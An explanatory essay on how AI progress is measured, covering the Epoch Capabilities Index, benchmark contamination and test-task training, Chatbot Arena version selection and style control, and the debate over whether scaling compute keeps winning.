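The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to avoid the floors and ceilings of individual benchmarks. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is from models tested on several of them. For example, Llama 2 7B scored 17% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where GPT-4 scored 92%. GPT-4 scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, where GPT-5 scored 87%. Chains of overlapping results like this one place Llama 2 7B and GPT-5 on the same scale, even if they were never tested on the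 same benchmark.

The index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula, C is the model's capability (its ECI), not compute. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A statistical fit estimates all three values together. On an invented benchmark with D = 140 and α = 0.2, models with an ECI of 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Each ten-point step in ECI adds the same amount to the log-odds of the score, though not to the score itself.

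Epoch AI set the ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes two temperatures. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model with 160 points isn't 14% more capable than one with 140. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The scale has no maximum, and a point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of compute. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete in METR's tests, so steady progress in ECI can mean exponential progress on another measure. Scores can also shift slightly as new results come in, even for models whose own results haven't changed.

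Critics object that the equal steps come from the formula rather than from anything Epoch AI has measured. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. It adds that the benchmarks depend on what current models can do, so the acceleration since 2024 might be partly an artefact of measurement. Developers who inflate benchmark scores by training towards the tests also inflate the index, a problem the next section covers.

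A single number also hides differences between skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but on the software engineering benchmarks it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both.

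## How training towards tests distorts comparisons

Developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge a new model, and they can raise its scores on them without improving it much at anything else. If test questions get into the training text, which is called contamination, the model can recall the answers and its score is invalid. A developer may instead train the model on other questions of the same kind. This is legitimate, but it gives the model an advantage over models that weren't trained this way. A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. In all three cases, the new model seems to get more out of its compute than older models did, which looks like a gain from better data or methods.

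### Old problems and new ones

The school mathematics problems in GSM8K have been public since 2021. To find out how much models benefit from having seen them, Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write 1,205 similar problems, named GSM1k, which they kept private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and invented new ones with a set number of steps, without using a language model. Other people then solved each problem, and the researchers discarded it if the answers disagreed.

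The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time; guessing would be right 20% of the time. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some of the results, in percent, were:

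| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6 |
| Llama 3 8B, after post-training | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6 |
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 50.2 | 44.8 | −5 |
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 55.2 | 54.4 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B, after post-training | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2 |

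No model's score fell by more than 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well as before. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept test questions out of the training data for its largest model only. They think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems in general, so having seen the test hardly affects their scores.

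Contamination probably explains only part of the drops. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But the Llemma models did not drop, even though their training text included a few GSM8K problems, and one Mistral-based model dropped by 7 points even though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Training on similar problems, or choosing the model version with the best GSM8K score, could also cause drops.

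### Leaked tests in 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more direct evidence of contamination. The study gave base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. A base model normally continues by inventing more questions in the same format. Some of these models instead wrote out real test questions that weren't in the prompt, word for word and with the right answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. It also copied a spelling mistake from HumanEval.

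The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Average score | With leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. This ranking may be too harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. The method can also miss leaks, since a model may have memorised a question without writing it out in this experiment. The results show that ERNIE's lead is unreliable, but they don't prove it is the weakest of the four.

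Fewer than 0.1% of MMLU's questions leaked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain its lead over the original GPT-4 on that test.

The evidence is less clear for models that work as agents. The researchers repeated an experiment that changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE. The success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the fall may be due to the changed tasks being harder.

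They also checked whether Kimi K3.1 Pro reproduced hidden grading rules from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. One task is to write a harmony in the style of Bach, and its instructions give no vocal ranges. When the researchers had the model list its instructions, the list included the exact ranges that the hidden test checks for all four voices. An automatic judge found that the model stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A stronger model may be better at guessing such rules, so this is weaker evidence than a copied test question.

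Leading closed models have probably seen some test questions too. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed hidden parts of existing test questions much more often than hidden parts of newly generated ones. This result doesn't show how much seeing the questions raised their scores.

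### Giving every model the same practice

From late 2023, some developers began to put instructions and question-and-answer examples into their pretraining text, or to choose the text by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this helped. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this equation:

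A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. "New" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

They then trained all 56 models on the same extra data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell by about 93% on MMLU and 97% on GSM8K, to 0.5 points on both tests, and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved greatly, some from the level of guessing, while newer ones improved little, presumably because they had already been trained on similar data.

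After the extra training, models with more compute still did clearly better on MMLU. The equation explained 99% of the variation in scores, up from 94%.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave the practice to older models only. The models that had the practice beat those that hadn't by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K, slightly more than the advantage newer models had shown.

They also changed the format of two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. These tests usually don't show the model the options. The answer that it considers most probable as a continuation of the question counts as its choice. With this scoring, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, a large advantage appeared:

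| Test | Advantage, usual format | Advantage, multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Conversely, when the researchers tested models on MMLU without showing the answer options, the newer models' advantage almost vanished. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain that advantage. Newer models were mainly better at handling the multiple-choice format and did not necessarily know more.

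The GSM8K result is different because practising mathematics problems teaches mathematics, so the 19 points were at least partly a real skill. But any developer could add that skill with about 200 million tokens of practice, a tiny amount next to the trillions used for pretraining. Both results fit Millidge's view that recent progress owes much to data that suits the tests, and they show that some of that progress was narrow and took little training.

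Giving every model the same practice also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed similar curves. The improvement in the best scores at each level of compute since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its earlier size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report the same problem on five more benchmarks. One of these is MMLU-Pro, where Mertens and colleagues measured 7.5-fold shared progress, so part of that progress may also come from practice.

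Newer models may reflect real progress even if they only match the scores of older models trained with the same compute, because many of them are smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which closely matches Llama 2 70B. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a well-proportioned model could reach Llama 3 8B's predicted loss with about a sixth of the compute that Llama 2 70B used. Matching Llama 2 70B therefore took improvements in text and methods worth roughly a sixfold increase in compute.

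### How practice moves apparent jumps

Practice also changes where abilities seem to emerge. Without it, the older models scored no better than guessing on MMLU until about 10²² FLOP, after which their scores rose quickly. The researchers tested the same models at several points during the extra training:

| Practice questions | Compute at which scores rise above guessing | Variation explained by a straight line in log compute |
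|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

With 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell by a factor of 23 and the jump became a nearly steady rise. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy had not removed the jump. Much of the jump apparently came from small models that had learned some of the answers but could not yet handle the format, a problem already seen in *It's All Training*.

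A compute-equivalent gain measured near such a threshold can therefore be misleading. If a new model has had this practice and an older one hasn't, the new one may seem to use its compute more than 20 times as efficiently, although a short round of fine-tuning would remove the difference.

### Choosing the version with the best score

Chatbot Arena, the voting site, has no fixed questions to leak, but developers can choose which version of a model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions there and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no privately tested versions from academic laboratories.

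Choosing the best of many scores can raise a model's reported score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the highest one is probably too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. In a simulation, choosing the best version brought much larger gains, though the paper inconsistently reports about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

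Arena, the organisation that now runs the site, replied that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It added that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. In its own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would fade as new votes came in.

A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a random error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average about 14 points above the true value, or 2.25 times that error. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of contests, and one with an 11-point lead wins 51.6%. Luck alone therefore matters little, except among nearly tied models.

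Real differences between versions could matter more. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defence, argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the winning version is better in general, but the site measures only what its visitors like. A company that tests 27 versions can match their taste more closely than one that enters a single version. The blogger Simon Willison objects that the policy encourages companies to game the ranking and hides useful information about the versions that did badly. Arena says that all developers may test several versions. It promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

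Companies whose models appear in many contests also collect many of the visitors' prompts, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human voters. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

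### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that was higher than GPT-4o's score and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The experimental version differed from the model that people could download.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please voters, and that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena released more than 2,000 of the contests and tested the public version too. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), though many of the scores around it were very close.

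Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him and reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A table that combines results from different models can't show what Meta's data or architecture achieved.

The public version was a decent model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models that Epoch was tracking when it was released. Much of the gap between 1417 and the public version's score probably came from tone and presentation rather than knowledge or reasoning.

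### What happens when the ranking allows for style

Voters tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), researchers tried to separate this preference from the quality of the content. They modelled the probability that model A beats model B as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ × z)))

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The term z measures how much the answers differ in style, and γ measures how much voters care about that difference. For length, z is based on

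(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that 20 extra tokens count for a lot in a very short answer and almost nothing in a long one. Three further terms cover headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect, about eight times that of lists, the next largest.

Ranking models by β alone moved many of them:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
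|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, August 2024 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, April 2024 | 11 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 17 | 13 |

When Arena controlled for style, the small models of mid-2024 fell, while Claude 3 Opus and the GPT-4 Turbo models, which were older and probably larger, rose. The April version of Gemini 1.5 Pro is an exception. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and tone to the style terms. Very positive answers had won 64% of their contests against neutral ones. With these terms added, Llama 4's experimental version and Grok-3 fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

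Both corrections may go too far. LMSYS points out that a longer answer can be a better one, for example when it works through a problem step by step. In such cases, style control lowers the model's score more than it should.

### Whether these effects favour small recent models

Many comparisons that seem to show the benefit of better data are between a small recent model and a large older one. GSM1k includes several such pairs. Phi-2 beat Llama 2 70B by 1.4 points on the public problems but lost by 4.0 on the new ones. The base version of Llama 3 8B trailed Llama 2 70B by 5.0 points on the public problems and by 9.6 on the new ones. Llama 3 70B was 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4 on the public problems and 2.3 behind on the new ones. Chance could explain much of any one of these shifts, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also small and recent, scored 4 points higher on the new problems than on the public ones.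 Still, the small recent models usually compared less well with the large older ones on the new problems, which agrees with the results on task practice and style.

The distortion is therefore probably real, and it leads people to give data and methods too much credit for general ability. It also makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-8B the same score on its combined index as DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters, or nearly five times as many counting only active ones. Qwen3-8B used about half as much training compute, by the 6ND formula. Either better training text or more practice on the kinds of questions in the index could explain the tie.

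But small recent models keep most of their performance on questions they can't have seen. Phi-2 solved half of the new GSM1k problems and came within 4 points of Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Llama 3 70B solved 90% of the problems, and GPT-4 solved 92%. On the changed programming tasks of 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 to 16 points lower but still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

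Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether scores rose over time at a fixed level of compute. For each benchmark, they estimated the score exceeded by only the top 2% of open models with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked whether later models exceeded it more often. From mid-2024 to March 2025, this threshold score barely moved on four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. If developers had increasingly inflated their scores on every benchmark, it should have risen on those four too. But the threshold would already include any inflation from before mid-2024.

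The limit kept rising on difficult mathematics. More practice or better training in reasoning could have caused this. The researchers also found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME competition.

The best models also score far higher on tests where Llama 4 Maverick did badly. Epoch AI lists a best score of 96% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where Maverick scored 0%, and 95% on SimpleBench, where Maverick scored 28%. Contamination of the older, widely copied benchmarks can't explain gains this large on different tests. But the gains don't show how much data and methods contributed, because the newer models may also have used far more compute.

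## Whether more compute must win in the long run

The best-known argument for betting on compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which predates GPT-3. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. People on both sides of the debate about scaling cite his short essay, often for claims he didn't make.

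### Sutton's argument

Sutton's reasoning goes as follows:

1. Computing power gets exponentially cheaper. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, researchers gain access to vastly more of it.
2. Most researchers nevertheless work as if their computing power were fixed. The main way to improve a system is then to build in what people know about the problem, and this does help at first.
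3. Built-in knowledge later stops helping. It complicates the system, which makes extra compute harder to use, and researchers who have invested in it are slow to give it up.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from rivals who scale up search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn which features to detect replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

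Methods still matter. The winners in these cases were themselves methods, and Sutton advises looking for ones that keep improving as compute grows. The transformer is a good example, since its measured advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

However, Sutton chose his cases after the fact, and a fair test would also count general methods that failed despite plenty of compute. Some built-in knowledge has also lasted. Sutton notes that vision networks still use convolution, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Millidge points out that the transformer's usual way of encoding positions assumes that nearby tokens tend to matter more to each other than distant ones.

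The premise about cheap computing is also in doubt. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites an estimate that training costs are rising about fivefold a year. If so, developers get most of their extra compute by spending more money, and no budget can grow fivefold a year for long. Raffel compares language models to airliners. Boeing once put its main effort into a supersonic plane, but faster flight cost too much, and today's airliners still resemble the 747. Scaling could likewise keep improving models but stop being worth the price, at least for users who ask for a recipe rather than the proof of a conjecture.

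### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

In 2020, the writer Gwern turned a similar idea into a prediction about neural networks in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. Gwern attributed to DeepMind a weaker hypothesis that researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of a mind, but that each part will then improve with scale.

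Learning to predict text should lead to intelligence because the easy patterns run out. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning words brings it down to 3 or 4. The model's sentences begin to make sense at about 2 bits, while people reach about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, a model has to get rare and difficult things right. Gwern estimates that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. A tiny improvement in average loss can therefore reflect an important new ability.

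Gwern had doubts about this argument because learning to reason might take more text than exists, models might use up their capacity on surface facts, or the architecture might be unable to represent abstractions at all. GPT-3 made these failures look less likely. But Gwern overstates GPT-3's progress by comparing GPT-2's loss in bits (3.3) with GPT-3's in natural-log units (1.73). In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, not by half.

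Gwern also suggested that recurrent networks would probably have worked, and that the advantage of transformers was mostly efficiency. That is plausible for redesigned recurrent networks such as xLSTM, but a traditional LSTM would have needed far too much compute.

### Millidge's five conditions

Gwern's hypothesis assumes that a scalable architecture already exists. In August 2026, Millidge described how much else has to work before extra compute brings steady gains:

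| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lower loss always means a better model of the data | A model can learn to sort images correctly while ignoring most of what they show |
| Data | Ever rarer patterns that a growing model can still learn | The text is so simple that larger models have nothing left to learn, or it is mostly noise |
| Architecture | The network can represent the patterns, and signals pass through it stably | Signals explode or fade away in deep networks |
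| Optimiser | Training keeps lowering the loss without becoming unstable | SGD, the simpler optimiser that AdamW replaced, usually fails at scale |
| Infrastructure | Thousands of chips work together and the code is correct | A bug that lets a model glimpse future tokens is harmless in a small model and ruins a large one |

Millidge thinks this explains why researchers took so long to discover scaling. Anyone could make a network bigger, but it usually didn't help because at least one of these conditions was not yet met.

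The list shows that developers must do more than buy chips, but it does not refute Sutton. Millidge himself restates the bitter lesson as the claim that the most valuable methods are those that remove obstacles to using more compute. Four of the five conditions fit this restatement well.

Data is the exception. Millidge says the main task with data is to match the training text to the skills people want. This gets harder as those skills get rarer in ordinary text, so laboratories pay experts to write examples. This builds in human knowledge, which by Sutton's third premise should help for a while and then hold progress back.

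Millidge and Gwern also disagree about what happens as models grow. Gwern wrote that larger networks learn more stably and that many problems vanish with size. Millidge says that keeping signals stable gets harder. OpenAI's experience supports Millidge's view, if gw is right about the company's long struggle to scale up pretraining.

### Why Sutton doubts language models

Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which he does not see as the end point of his lesson. He told Patel in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*) that language models use massive amounts of compute but also large amounts of human knowledge, and can scale only "up to the limits of the Internet."

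Sutton's main objection is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen if it acts. An animal tries something, sees the result and adjusts. A deployed language model may say how it expects a user to reply, but its parameters don't change if the user replies differently. Sutton also argues that predicting tokens isn't a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.

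Patel replied that imitation could give reinforcement learning a starting point, because a model trained on human text already gets some answers right. The evidence on post-training supports this, since a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always had been, because researchers became locked into that approach.

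He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the founders consider synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator. Experiments so far show gains from rewritten text, but only in today's models, and those gains are consistent with Sutton's premises.

### Hooker's case against bigger models

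In her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, argues that the link between training compute and performance is weakening and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Her examples include Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere that outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

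In an earlier essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) gave broader evidence from submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In about two years, the average score of the best model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.6% to 77.2%. The number of larger models that scored below the best small one also grew.

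This evidence is weaker than it looks. The chart shows only the large models that smaller ones beat, and their number would tend to rise simply because people kept submitting models. It doesn't compare the best small model with the best large one. Compute also grew even at a fixed parameter count, because developers were training small models on more and more text. Training on questions like those in the tests probably raised scores too.

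Some smaller models also depend on larger ones. Hooker lists distillation among the techniques that reduce the need for compute, but distillation requires training a larger teacher model first. Neither objection explains the Falcon example, because Falcon was larger than Llama 3 8B and used more compute, and Meta released Llama 3 8B before finishing its own largest model.

When an audience member at a conference raised the point about teachers, Hooker (2026), in *Adaption Labs*, accepted that frontier models remain large, but made the narrower prediction that leading laboratories will not increase the size of their pretrained models another fourfold under the current architecture. She has a financial interest in this prediction, as Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million for her AI startup*, describes her company as a bet on smaller models.

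A fourfold increase is plausible. From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI increased total parameters 2.8-fold and active parameters 3.3-fold. But most leading laboratories keep their models' sizes secret. Hooker also accepts that a new architecture could change the limit. If OpenAI's latest models do pass tokens through the same layers repeatedly, it is debatable whether that counts as a new architecture.

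Hooker and Gwern agree that scaling helps networks learn rare patterns, but disagree about how valuable that is. Hooker explains that training minimises average error, so networks learn common patterns early and need far more capacity for rare ones. She therefore considers scaling a wasteful way to learn a small part of the data. Gwern thinks that small part is where the reasoning is. DeepSeek's V4 models support both views, since the larger one gained most on obscure facts but also did better on harder reasoning tests.

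Hooker's examples don't contradict Sutton, who never claimed that the model with more parameters wins. She also expects the next large gain in efficiency to need an entirely different architecture, which is close to what Sutton expects.

### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, believes that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). While a language model predicts the exact next token, a JEPA model compresses its input into an abstract summary and predicts that, so it doesn't have to predict every unimportant detail.

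LeCun wants to use such predictions as a world model, which lets a system estimate the results of an action before taking it. His company, AMI Labs, is working on this. In one experiment, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. That is encouraging for robotics, but nobody has shown that the approach can match language models at language, mathematics or programming.

### Sutskever and the data people need

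Sutskever's doubts carry weight because he did much to promote scaling. In November 2025, he told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that the field had gone from an age of research (2012 to 2020) to an age of scaling (2020 to 2025), and was now returning to research "with big computers". He agreed that 100 times more scale would make models different, but doubted it would transform everything.

His two reasons are that pretraining data is finite and that models generalise much worse than people. He compares the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and probably has the better career. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks to resemble benchmarks.

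Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, from birth to the age of 20, would read about 1.8 billion words. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is several thousand times as much text. People also learn by seeing, touching and acting, which this comparison leaves out.

Driving is a popular but poor example. Transformer contrasts the 50 hours of supervised practice that Florida requires of a learner with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. That total is not the minimum the cars needed to learn, and a teenager starts with many years of experience of seeing and moving.

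Evolution may have given people a further head start, and Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. But he points out that language, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them in the same way. If people still learn these quickly, they probably have a better general way of learning. He acknowledges that neurons may perform more computation than researchers think, in which case people might be using extra compute to make up for scarce data.

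Human learning shows that a learner can be more efficient than current models, but not that current methods will fall short, since a less efficient learner can still reach the same ability with enough data and compute. The argument that they will fall short is stronger where data is scarce and hard to generate, as in many kinds of practical work.

Sutskever also argues that good ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer won acceptance only as people tested it with increasing compute, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever's company, SSI, had raised $3 billion, less than OpenAI reportedly spent on experiments in a year, so he too has an interest in the largest computers being unnecessary.

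### What the results of 2026 change

In 2026, AI models proved or disproved long-standing mathematical conjectures. No text contained these proofs or disproofs, so memory alone can't explain them. They count most against the view that language models only recall what they have read. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* attributes this view to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoting him as calling the models "glorified memorization machines" that work because the internet contains the answers to most common questions.

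They also weaken Sutskever's comparison with the overtrained student, at least in mathematics, because proving an open conjecture takes more than techniques drilled for a test. They don't show how much data the models needed, so his point about efficiency stands. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that year shows that pretraining could still improve more than his talk of a new age implied. But OpenAI credits long-term research as well as compute, which supports him.

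Sutton had excluded mathematics from his objection to language models before most of these results appeared. He told Patel in 2025 that finding a proof resembles planning, with a clear goal and rules a computer can follow, whereas facts about the physical world have to be learned from experience. The proofs therefore don't test that objection. They fit his 2019 essay well, since a system that tries many approaches and learns from checked answers uses both search and learning. But they count against his warning about starting from human knowledge, because models pretrained on human text have gone well beyond that text, and so far it hasn't held them back.

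LeCun's claim is about scaling alone, but the successful models also used reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Mathematics also doesn't involve the physical world. The proofs are only indirect evidence about Hooker's argument because the models' sizes are unknown. The breakthroughs give Gwern's hypothesis some support because they came after loss had fallen further, but better post-training could also have caused them.

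### What would change each side's mind

Some of these claims are too vague to refute. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate the claim that error falls as a power law of compute from the claim that new abilities emerge as error falls. They argue that experiments can refute the first but not the second, because nobody predicts exactly which abilities will appear and when. Sutton's claim has a similar problem, because it is about "the long run" and any failure can be dismissed as too early to count.

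The claims become testable if their supporters accept observations like these as evidence against them:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Sutton: general methods that use compute win | Compute becomes far cheaper over a decade, and systems built on human knowledge keep their lead |
| Sutton: language models are the wrong starting point | An agent built on a language model learns continuously from experience and beats agents that started without human text |
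| Gwern: larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour | Loss stops falling despite more compute and varied data, or keeps falling while abilities stay the same |
| Hooker: larger pretrained models are no longer worthwhile | A leading laboratory trains a model more than four times larger with the same architecture, and it improves broadly |
| LeCun: scaled-up language models will not reach human level | A language model with no separate world model learns unfamiliar physical tasks about as well as people do |
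| Sutskever: 100 times more scale would not transform everything | The present recipe, scaled up 100-fold, closes most of the gap in generalisation between models and people |

Only Hooker has given a number that others can check. A new architecture that learned from as little data as a person does would show that LeCun or Sutskever was right about language models, but it would not refute Sutton if it also kept improving with more compute.
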